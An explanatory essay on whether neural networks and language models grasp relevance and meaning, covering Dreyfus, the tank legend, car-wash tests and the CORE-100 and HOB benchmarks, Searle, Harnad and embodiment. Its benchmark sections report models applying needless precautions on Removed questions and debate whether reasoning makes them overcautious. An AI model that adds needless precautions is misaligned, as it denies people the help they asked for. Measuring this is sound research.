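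This matters when the shop wants to change how it handles refunds. A manager can delete the rule about unopened goods and know which customers will be affected, but retraining a network on a few new refunds may change its answers to requests that look unrelated. It also matters for unforeseen cases, which the refund program treated all alike under its "otherwise" rule. In the network, the formulas on either side of a test give the same result at the border. For example, both rules above give −0.5 when 3 × hazard equals late. An unforeseen request therefore tends to get an answer close to those for the most similar requests, by the network's measure of similarity.

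People still make some of the choices. Dreyfus (1992) pointed out that a chess network's designer has to describe each position to the network by the types and locations of the pieces. A language model's inputs are tokens, which nobody selected for their relevance to refunds, though people do choose the training text.

### Skill without a stated theory

Dreyfus and his brother welcomed networks as evidence for their view of skill. They thought symbolic AI had failed because it assumed that every kind of intelligent behaviour depends on a theory that someone could write down. They suggested that everyday knowledge of physical things may not depend on any such theory. A child who plays with liquids and solids for several years may simply learn to recognise typical cases and respond to them. A network that learns from examples could do the same, without anyone having to state what liquids are.

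Dreyfus took his main evidence from NETtalk, an early network that learned to read English text aloud. For each string of seven characters, its trainers supplied the correct pronunciation of the middle letter. The network started with random weights and produced noise, but after many hours of training it produced speech that a native speaker could easily understand. Researchers then looked for higher-order features that its internal units had learned to detect, but found none that appeared consistently when they repeated the training from different random weights. Dreyfus concluded that coping with a task doesn't require extracting a theory of it.

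This was weak evidence, since failing to find features in one small network may only show that the search was too crude. Keller and Eisenmann review later work that identified units in language models that respond to specific concepts, and groups of units that carry out several steps of symbolic reasoning. *Building Heideggerian AI*, an opinion essay by Components, argues that if Dreyfus framed the question correctly, working neural networks have falsified rationalism, the philosophical tradition behind symbolic AI. But the success of language models shows only that engineers don't need to state a theory in advance. Training may still produce something like a partial theory inside the network.

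### What counts as the same kind of case?

Dreyfus and his brother also thought that networks had the same problem that had made hand-written rules fail. A useful network must generalise, which means treating new inputs as it learned to treat examples of the same type. But any set of examples fits more than one type. The sequence 2, 4, 8 can continue with 16 if each number doubles, or with 14 if the gaps grow by two. Most people find 16 more natural, and intelligence tests depend on that. A network that produces 14 may still have generalised, but from a different pattern.

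More examples reduce the ambiguity but don't remove it. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, observed that two networks can agree on tens of thousands of training cases and respond completely differently to new ones, depending on details such as their starting weights. Designers could restrict in advance which generalisations a network can learn, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that the network then has only the intelligence its designer built in for one context, and lacks the common sense to adapt to another.

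Dreyfus illustrated the worry with a story about tanks. Researchers working for the army photographed a forest without tanks and then, on a later day, with tanks partly hidden among the trees. They trained a network to tell the two sets apart. It succeeded even on photographs held out of training, but failed on new photographs of the same forest. Eventually someone noticed that the original tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

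Dreyfus told this as fact, but it probably never happened. He and his brother had introduced it as a "legend" in their 1992 article. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online investigation, collects many versions, which differ on whether the tanks were American or Soviet and whether the network was responding to the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed. None leads back to a report of the experiment. *Detecting Tanks* adds that nobody has come forward to correct the story, although many people would have worked on such a project.

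The most likely origin is a question at a conference. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk from about fifty years earlier on a network that detected tanks in photographs. He had suggested to the speakers that the network was only distinguishing a bright picture from a dim one. He didn't mention in the email whether anyone tested this. The speakers may have been Laveen Kanal and a colleague, who developed a tank detector for the US Army in the early 1960s. Kanal later wrote that the detector worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

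There is better evidence for other examples of the same problem. Marvin Minsky described how a friend in Italy trained a simple network to tell Bach's chorales from music students' exercises. Minsky noticed that the two sets of scores usually had different notes in one corner of the page, and his friend confirmed that the network was using them. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, researchers in 2019 found that an older type of image classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark. A neural network trained on the same collection used the horse itself, though it may have relied on the sky to recognise aeroplanes. In a 2011 study of another older type, a classifier's accuracy on cars fell from 57% to 36% when the researchers tested it on a different collection of pictures. These classifiers failed less completely than the network in the story, because they had usually learned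 something about the object as well as its background.

### What language models have answered

Some of the brothers' doubts are out of date. In 1988 they reported that networks had difficulty with problems that need several steps, but Keller and Eisenmann cite a gold-medal performance by language models at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems require long chains of reasoning. In 1992 Dreyfus also thought that substantial progress towards brain-inspired AI was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because computers had too little memory.

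Language models have also weakened his dilemma about generalisation. Their designers train them to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, without specifying a set of acceptable generalisations for each task, and the models can handle a wide range of tasks. One likely reason is that people wrote most of that text, so it is full of evidence about which cases people treat as alike. Engineers then often adjust the weights using human ratings of the model's answers. The brothers had claimed that a network must share the brain's size, architecture and socialisation to generalise as people do. That claim now looks too strong for much of what people do with language.

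Dreyfus also made an argument about how a machine could learn what is relevant, using the example of a baseball manager who sends in a substitute batter. The team's owner complains that the substitute has the lower batting average. The manager replies that the substitute has the higher average in day games, and this is a day game. The owner answers that he does worse against left-handed pitchers, and a left-hander is pitching. Whether each fact matters depends on the others, so Dreyfus thought a program would need separate statistics for every combination. With 30 yes-or-no facts, there are over a billion combinations. Attention doesn't need a separate record for each one, because the same tables of weights produce shares for any combination, including those that never occurred in training. However, the largest share may not go to the fact that should decide the case, and only tests of the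 models can show whether it does.

A language model may differ from us in which situations it treats as "the same type", as an older model illustrates. Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs by describing someone who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and asking what the person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, passed standard tests of this sort. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, but the model often still answered that the person thought it held chocolate. Other researchers later found that many such errors disappeared when they stated that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. The model could apparently use this fact when the prompt included it, but didn't reliably infer it from the word "transparent".

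In-context learning also addresses only part of Dreyfus's worry about a changing world. He wrote that a network trained on answers that were once correct cannot recognise a situation in which they have become wrong, so a person has to notice and supply new ones. Today that person can often put the new facts in the prompt instead of retraining the model, and software can sometimes fetch them automatically. But Dreyfus also considered the energy crisis of 1973, when the oil-exporting countries changed the economy so abruptly that even an expert might not have known the new correct answers. No search would have found answers that nobody had yet worked out. He thought such cases called for a system that could learn from the results of its own actions, and described reinforcement learning as "a small step in the right direction".

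## Do language models notice the unstated fact that decides a case?

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The prompt didn't mention the deciding fact, that the car has to be at the car wash. Anyone who knows what a car wash is can supply that fact, whereas someone had to look up the recall of the kettle.

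A few days later, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Only 11 answered "drive" on the first attempt. When he asked each model ten more times, five were right every time, 33 were never right, and the other 15 varied. The usual reason given in the wrong answers was that a short walk saves fuel. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" the first time, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten repeats it gave the same argument but concluded "walk" every time.

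Wunderlich ran the test for Opper, a company that sells access to models and tools for giving them context, and in his post he presents the failures as a reason to use such tools. He also had the survey firm Rapidata give 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich writes that people beat 48 of the 53 models, but his counts give 46, since seven models were right at least eight times in ten. Some people may have pressed a button without thinking, but the question is evidently harder than it looks.

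The models' errors don't seem to come from a lack of information about car washes. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (February 2026), Jo asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, and it answered wrongly 20 times out of 20. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The question was leading, but the model could only answer it by using information it already had about car washes.

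Jo also tried adding facts to the prompt, including that the car was parked in the driveway, and the model got 6 out of 20 right. When Jo instead made it write down the situation and the task before answering, it got 17 out of 20 right. In all 17 correct answers, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones as getting the person there. Once the model has written "get your car to the car wash", those words are in its context window and can influence the rest of the answer.

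Other questions cause similar trouble. *BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 short questions of 20 kinds. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking (a setting in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers), got 80.3% right. The eight models averaged 40.0% on questions like the car wash, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. This figure is rough because there were only five questions of each kind. Tang claims that every human sees the answer to the rental-car question immediately, but tested no people, and Rapidata's survey makes the claim doubtful.

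Models may do better when the prompt states all the facts and they only have to pick out the relevant ones, which is closer to the task that Dennett's robots failed. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, June 2025) gave 13 models ten facts about a city, including mimosa in bloom and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. Oka asked which facts affected the route to the library, then added that a path had closed. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 points out of 60, while six small models averaged 10 or less. These scores are weak evidence because ChatGPT-4o, one of the 13 models tested, graded the answers. The prompt also included no map, so there was no correct route to check the answers against.

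### Why a right answer is ambiguous

A correct answer doesn't show that a model noticed the unstated fact. A refund program that paid every customer would get the recalled kettle right without checking for a recall. Similarly, a model asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash might answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because that is its usual answer to such questions. To distinguish the two, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, removed the hidden requirement and checked whether the answer changed. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash doesn't need the car there, so the answer should change to "walk".

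They wrote two versions of each scenario: an Active version, in which the requirement applies, and a Removed version, in which it doesn't. Let p_A be the proportion of answers to the Active version that choose the action the requirement calls for, such as driving. Let p_R be the proportion of answers to the Removed version that choose this same action, which is now unnecessary. Selectivity is the difference:

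S = p_A − p_R

A model that always drives when it should and never when it shouldn't has S = 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always drives has S = 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that chooses by coin toss. Claude Opus 4.6 had p_A = 1.00 and p_R = 0.18, so its selectivity was 0.82. A test with only Active questions would have given Opus a perfect score, although the model took the needless precaution in 18% of its answers to the Removed versions.

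A little algebra shows when the usual kind of test flatters a model. The model's accuracy over both versions is the average of p_A and 1 − p_R. Subtracting this from its accuracy on the Active version alone gives:

p_A − ½(p_A + 1 − p_R) = ½[p_R − (1 − p_A)]

Here p_R is how often the model applies a requirement that isn't there, and 1 − p_A is how often it misses one that is. The usual score is therefore too high whenever p_R is greater than 1 − p_A. For Claude Opus 4.6 the excess is ½(0.18 − 0), or 0.09.

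### One hundred matched pairs

This comparison works only if the deciding fact is all that changes between the two versions. Li and colleagues therefore built a benchmark called CORE-100, in which the versions differ in length by at most two words. One pair replaces "couch" with "lamp", which changes the object from one too heavy to carry to one a person can carry easily. Five people rated each version of each scenario. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the right action and two other people agreed that only the intended fact had changed. They kept 100 of 141 candidates.

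In July 2026 ten models answered each question seven times by choosing between two labelled options. These are the results for six of them and for the human raters:

| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
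| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

Of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest. All ten over-applied requirements more often than they missed them, so a test with only Active questions would have overstated how well every model did. It would also have ranked them differently, since Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on Active questions but fourth on selectivity.

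Only DeepSeek V4 Pro beat the human raters' score of 0.867, but that score is optimistic because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep. Scenarios that divided the raters were removed before the human score was calculated. A new group of people would probably do somewhat worse, so the best models may be closer to people than the table suggests.

The models were weakest on questions where some object has to be present, like the car at the car wash. On these, p_A averaged 0.73 across the ten models, compared with 0.92 to 1.00 for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 scored 0.47 and Llama 4 Scout 0.28, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

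The Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), an earlier and larger benchmark by Li and colleagues, showed the same pattern in the first half of 2026. Its 500 prompts also include other requirements, such as that a shop is open or that a petrol station repairs tyres. Fourteen models averaged 84.2% on the prompts where a requirement applied, but 61.5% where an object had to be present.

### How much the hidden fact counts

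A model might miss the requirement entirely, or it might take it into account but give it too little weight. To find out which, Li and colleagues used seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, so that researchers can read off the exact probability of each possible next word. They asked about the car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and calculated a score for each:

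s = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

A positive score favours walking. The researchers scored a trip to get coffee in the same way, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For the car wash, distance shouldn't matter, since the car has to be there. If that requirement settled the decision, the car-wash score would stay below zero and barely change with distance.

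The car wash score fell with distance much as the coffee score did (correlations between 0.80 and 0.97), but was lower by a roughly constant amount. At 10 metres, for example, the model Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. The requirement lowered the score by 3.5, but a score of 4.9 still favours walking by more than 130 to 1. The shortest tested distance at which this model favoured driving was 2 kilometres for the car wash and 5 kilometres for coffee.

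Although attention allows one fact to change how much another matters, here the models behaved more like the toy refund network, as if the requirement were just one more number to add. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven to favour driving at the car wash 100 metres away. Its preference for walking was weak to begin with, scoring only 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so the requirement made its score negative without having an unusually large effect.

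Adding up considerations can work if the decisive one carries enough weight. When Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheap shop that couldn't do the job, five of six models rejected it at every price. The scores also measure what a model would answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving on all six wordings of the 100-metre question, but in Wunderlich's test, where models also wrote down their reasons, it chose "drive" only once in ten attempts. Still, HOB's written answers are also consistent with models adding up considerations. When Li and colleagues weakened the misleading cue in 19 scenarios, for example by putting the car wash further away, average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3%.

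### Testing the remedies and the graders

Li and colleagues tested whether stating the requirement helps by adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". Any extra clause about the couch might make a model give the couch more weight, so they compared this clause with an irrelevant one about the couch's light grey cover. Stating the requirement raised accuracy by 0.11 to 0.16 more than the irrelevant clause did for the three models that had missed requirements most often, and by at most 0.07 more for the others. Adding such a clause helps only if the person asking already knows which fact the model will miss.

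More general instructions helped little. Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Selectivity reliably improved in only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction, rising by 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break the goal into steps.

Listing the conditions had looked much more useful on HOB, but the improvement in Llama 4 Scout's overall score, for instance, from 51.2% to 57.8%, came entirely from prompts without a hidden requirement. On prompts with one, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. There is a similar doubt about Jo's success with written tasks. Jo never asked about an errand that didn't need the car, so the instruction may have made Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at noticing the requirement or just more likely to recommend driving.

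Grading can also mislead. Researchers often have a language model mark the answers because reading thousands takes too long. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark 480 answers from CORE-100 twice, and compared its marks with those of a simple program that read the chosen option. When GPT-5.4 was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it agreed with the program every time. But when its instructions also described the requirement from the Active version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong. A test with such a grader would make a perfectly selective model look overcautious on nearly every Removed question.

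### Is the fact there but unused?

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, followed up HOB by looking for the requirement inside two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's vector for the last token of a prompt and predicts whether the prompt is Active or Removed. Using each model's best layer, the probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B on scenarios it wasn't trained on.

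A probe can find information in a vector that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also tried activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another and checks whether the answer changes. They ran each model on a prompt that stated the requirement, saved the last token's vector, and substituted it into a run on the ordinary Active prompt. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the log-odds of the correct answer from 1.40 to 7.78, multiplying the odds by about 590. The same substitution lowered the log-odds on the Removed prompts by only 0.84. In GPT-OSS-20B, the log-odds on Active prompts changed by only 0.07. The researchers conclude that models often represent the requirement but fail to use it in the decision.

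The probes are weaker evidence for this than their accuracy suggests. The follow-up calls its 100 scenarios "CORE100", but they came from HOB. The researchers collected the models' answers in May 2026, before the July plan for the validated CORE-100 pairs. The follow-up's Removed prompts probably came from HOB too, and the two versions in each HOB pair differ in length by about ten words on average. In an audit of 100 HOB pairs, only four met the standard for CORE-100. A probe could do well on pairs like these by detecting typical differences in wording or length, even if the model hadn't represented the requirement.

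The patching result is harder to dismiss for Qwen3-14B, because the same vector had such different effects on Active and Removed prompts. It shows that inserting information about the requirement can change this model's answer, but not that the model normally has the information and leaves it unused. For GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers patched one vector at one layer, and the model may use the information elsewhere. Jo's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself when asked about the car supports the weaker claim that a model can have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it until something in the text brings it up.

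### Does more reasoning make models overcautious?

The follow-up also reports that reasoning makes models over-apply requirements. When the researchers turned on thinking in Claude Opus 4.6, its accuracy on Removed prompts fell from 0.604 to 0.04, and three other models fell to 0.22 or below. Simply telling models to think step by step also appeared to do great damage. On the validated CORE-100 pairs, the same kind of instruction had almost no effect. The table shows how far accuracy on Removed prompts fell in each study:

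| Model | Follow-up, May 2026 | CORE-100, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.404 | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.569 | 0.013 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.468 | 0.003 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.637 | −0.005 (a slight rise) |

The different items may explain part of this. Even without the instruction, GPT-OSS-120B missed requirements more often than it over-applied them in the follow-up, but did the reverse on CORE-100. The grader is another likely cause. A simple program read the chosen option on CORE-100, while another language model, Qwen3-32B, marked the answers in the follow-up. The follow-up doesn't report whether this grader saw the Active version's requirement when it marked the Removed answers. If it did, that would produce the same collapse in marks.

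DeepSeek R1's results also suggest that something other than reasoning was responsible. The follow-up test set four limits on how much the models could think, but R1 has no such setting, so it should have scored about the same as in the main test. Instead, its accuracy on Removed prompts was 0.764 in the main test and between 0.17 and 0.20 in the follow-up. The follow-up also gives Claude Opus 4.6 an impossible accuracy of −0.02 at the highest limit.

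This leaves little support for the claim that more reasoning makes models overcautious. Results on the CORE-100 pairs, which don't rely on a grader, show that models do over-apply requirements, but the three general instructions changed the rate on those pairs by at most 0.05. A fourth, stranger instruction told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable, and it raised the share of answers with needless precautions by 31 percentage points. Li and colleagues, who ran these tests, haven't varied the amount of thinking on CORE-100, so longer thinking might still have an effect. Tang found that extended thinking raised accuracy on BrainBench by about three points in two models, but BrainBench has no Removed versions that could reveal overcaution.

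Language models often recognise the unstated fact that they are being tested, so these failures don't amount to a general inability to notice such facts. The CORE-100 scores are for models as of July 2026, and newer ones may do better. The car-wash question also spread so widely in February that it may be in their training data. If a newer model answers "drive", it is worth asking it about the gift card too.

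## Is responding to context the same as understanding a situation?

Suppose a newer model tells the car owner to drive, tells the person buying a gift card to walk, and gets every similar question right. Many people would still say that it understands nothing about car washes and only processes symbols quickly. The best-known argument for this view is decades older than language models.

### The Chinese room

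In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle discussed Roger Schank's programs, which used scripts to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, such a program could output "no", although the story doesn't mention whether he did. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

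Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes against the rules and passes out other shapes, which the people outside read as sensible answers. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he has no idea what the stories are about. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

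Searle's Chinese room is a rule-based system, but he later extended the argument to neural networks by imagining a gym full of people who each do the work of one unit. The argument also applies to language models, since a person could in principle do a model's arithmetic with pencil and paper.

A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that he contained the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. But he would then answer questions about the hamburger correctly in Chinese while knowing nothing about it when asked in English. His ignorance in English doesn't settle whether the process that produces the Chinese answers amounts to understanding.

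Searle's Chinese room thought experiment shows that a person can carry out the steps of a program without understanding what its symbols are about. To extend this conclusion to the whole system, Searle also has to assume that handling symbols by their shape can never be enough to give them meaning, which his opponents deny. He compared a program to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't make anyone wet, but he accepted that a machine could understand. He thought the brain was a machine that does, because of its particular causal powers.

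### How much does speed matter?

In practice, nobody could compute a language model's output by hand. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. Someone doing one operation every second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first token of an answer.

In *Fast Thinking* (1987), Daniel Dennett argued that a creature isn't intelligent in practice, however elaborate its reasoning, if it works out what matters in a changing situation too late to act. His imagined robot R1D1, which was still making deductions when a bomb went off, is a good example. If Dennett is right, it is odd to complain that a machine "only" processes quickly, because doing the right processing quickly is part of intelligence.

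This argument shows that a system can be too slow to be intelligent, but not that speed can make a system understand. Blockhead, the imaginary creature with a programmed response to everything, might look up its responses very quickly. Dennett thinks that a process with the right organisation needs nothing more to understand, provided it runs fast enough to control an agent in the world. Searle thinks such a process could still lack understanding, and facts about speed don't settle their disagreement.

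In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland explain why a slow version might mislead us. They imagine a critic of James Clerk Maxwell, who proposed in the 1860s that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a magnet in a dark room, which should produce electromagnetic waves according to Maxwell. The room stays dark, so the critic concludes that such waves can't be light. But the room stays dark because a hand moves back and forth only a few times a second, while visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second. Similarly, a man shuffling symbols may seem to have nothing to do with understanding only because we picture the process at the wrong speed and scale.

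The luminous room makes our intuition about the Chinese room poor evidence, but it doesn't provide evidence that the room understands. Physicists had measurements that supported Maxwell's theory, whereas we have no comparable theory of which computations would amount to understanding. The Churchlands doubted that hand-written rules would ever produce a thinking machine, and expected more from networks organised like the brain. They thought it mattered how a system arrives at its answers, and saying that "it merely processes quickly" leaves this out.

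### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how someone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more characters. He concluded that some symbols have to be connected to things in another way, for example through a network that learns to recognise horses and stripes from camera images. Other symbols can then be defined using these. Such a system could learn that a zebra is a striped horse and recognise one on first sight. So even for Harnad, most words could get their meaning from text, as long as enough others were connected to the world.

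The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which words tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It can keep up small talk for a while. Then A writes that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

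Bender and Koller put a question like this to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and got useless replies. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Their advantage over the octopus, which overheard only two people, is that their training text contains countless descriptions of bears, sticks and emergencies. The octopus story has therefore turned out to be a poor prediction of what a system trained on text could say. But Bender and Koller also defined meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to convey by them. Under that definition, good advice about bears doesn't show that the model grasps any meaning.

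In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding and Large Language Models*, the philosopher Christoph Durt uses "co-text" for the text around a word and "context" for everything that bears on its meaning, including the speaker's purpose, the culture and the physical surroundings. For example, "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, and the difference may depend on something nobody wrote down. Durt argues that language models don't understand language because they work only with co-text.

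The computer scientist Christopher Manning disagrees, citing the example of the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has never seen or heard one, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, knows part of what the word means. Manning concludes that connections between words can carry meaning for language models too. Durt replies that the definition helps only because the reader already understands some of its other words. Babies understand something of what the people around them are doing before they learn words, and he thinks that language builds on this understanding.

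Keller and Eisenmann note that many of the most powerful language models now process images and audio by turning them into tokens. A model trained on pictures as well as text can link the word "kettle" to the look of a kettle, which is roughly what Harnad asked for. Durt argues that this changes nothing fundamental, because for the model a camera's output is only more data that relates to other data. Searle had made much the same argument about putting his room inside a robot.

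This reply may also rule out human understanding. A human brain receives nerve impulses, not the kettle itself, and those impulses relate to other nerve impulses. If they can connect us to the world, Durt needs to explain why a camera signal can't do the same for a machine. He can point to our shared life with other people, but sharing a life is a different requirement from having more than data.

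Sight makes some facts easier to learn, but text can provide many of them. Some evidence suggests that a lack of sight causes particular mistakes. Keller and Eisenmann attribute GPT-3.5's errors about the transparent bag of popcorn to the model learning about the world only through language. But adding a sentence that stated the missing fact often corrected those errors, and people blind from birth know that others can see through glass.

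Durt accepts that co-text can make up for missing context to a remarkable degree, because people wrote the training text while living in the wider context. Experiments can show how far it does so, whether or not we call the result understanding.

### Do a model's words mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that without intentions, a model's words have no literal meaning. Suppose Sita sees something caught in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window", but the object is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she said something false, even if everyone else could see the equipment and thought she was talking about it. "Bat" therefore meant the animal because Sita intended it to. If a language model without intentions produces the same sentence, they argue, nothing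 determines which kind of bat the sentence is about.

They extend this beyond ambiguous words to any string of letters, since it could belong to many possible languages. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean a car's trunk in Britain. A speaker's intentions and beliefs connect the string to one set of conventions.

Some philosophers answer that a speaker can borrow a word's meaning from other people. In an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel actually proved it, so everything Lucy believes about Peano is false. She has still said something about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Language models also got their words from people who used those words to refer to things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that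 Lucy has to intend to use the name as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models with photocopiers, which have no intentions but produce meaningful copies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy has meaning, because the machine preserves what the author wrote, but they argue that a language model preserves only statistical patterns. If another community's texts looked exactly like ours but its words all meant something else, a model trained on those texts would learn the same weights and produce the same answers, so its weights can't determine what the words are about.

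It isn't clear that such a community is possible. People write that bats leave their caves at dusk because that is what bats do. Another community could produce the same enormous body of text only if the things it wrote about were related in much the same way. Even if the weights were identical, the two models would have learned their words from different people, which is the difference Mandelkern and Linzen think matters.

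The argument also relies on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model encodes the letters of "bat" in the same vector whichever sense the writer meant. This is true of the table where the model first looks up a token, but not of the later layers, where attention has changed the vector to fit the surrounding text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require fairly little for a speaker to have an intention. She doesn't need to think about conventions, or even be able to state the intention. She only needs an internal representation that explains her use of the word, as Sita's concept of the flying mammal explains why she says "bat". If a language model has one internal state for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and these states control its use of the word, it seems to have some of what they require. They could still object that nothing makes the first state about animals. But experiments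 can test whether a model has such states and whether they affect what it writes.

Their conclusion has less practical effect than it might seem, because they agree that people can gain knowledge by treating a model's output as if a competent English speaker had written it. A child can learn something true from a chatbot's statement that a bat is a mammal that can fly, even if the words have no literal meaning, as they claim.

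### Does relevance depend on having a body?

Hubert Dreyfus thought computers lacked a body rather than intentions. In *What Computers Can't Do* he describes someone who reaches for a glass of water and gets milk by mistake. The first sip tastes of neither. Once the person realises it is milk, they can recognise details such as whether it is fresh or sour. They don't consider petrol, because being at a meal already limits what they expect.

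Dreyfus held that such expectations are bodily skills, which can't be replaced by a list of hypotheses to check. A blind man using a cane feels the objects it touches, without calculating the cane's position or noticing the pressure on his palm. People can also tell, without checking for particular features, whether they are coping with something. Dreyfus called this "maximum grasp", a term from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. What counts as a good grasp depends on the person's goal and the situation, so Dreyfus thought no rule could define it in advance.

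The example Dreyfus found most striking was that people can hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds, depending on what they expect the sentence to mean. In the early 1970s, programs could recognise only between about 20 and 100 sound patterns, and Dreyfus thought that going much further would require a body. Software without a body now transcribes ordinary conversation, partly by using the surrounding words to decide between similar sounds. He was right that the whole sentence affects how we hear its parts, but using that context doesn't require a body.

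His claim may be more plausible for physical skills. He pointed out that scratching your back isn't a small variation on scratching your ear, although the two places are close together, and that researchers had great difficulty programming a robot arm to handle such discontinuities. Engineers have since trained networks to turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), covers such systems alongside chatbots and extends the term "language model" to models that process images and commands for tools.

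Robots run by neural networks test Dreyfus's doubt that a digital computer could control an artificial body well enough. This doubt is narrower than the claim people often attribute to him, since he saw no reason in principle why someone couldn't build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were enough like ours. If one of these robots copes with a cluttered kitchen, it will have the skill he thought it would lack. He could still argue that the robot has no needs, so nothing in the kitchen matters to it, but that objection is about whether the robot cares rather than whether it can recognise what is relevant.

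### Understanding in degrees

These arguments mostly treat understanding as something a system either has or lacks, but Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, divide it into tiers. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they look for such connections inside networks.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which connects different signs of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge, so it wasn't a general pattern for bridges or landmarks. The researchers then raised the pattern's activity to ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical form,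 the model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," which shows that the pattern affects what the model writes.

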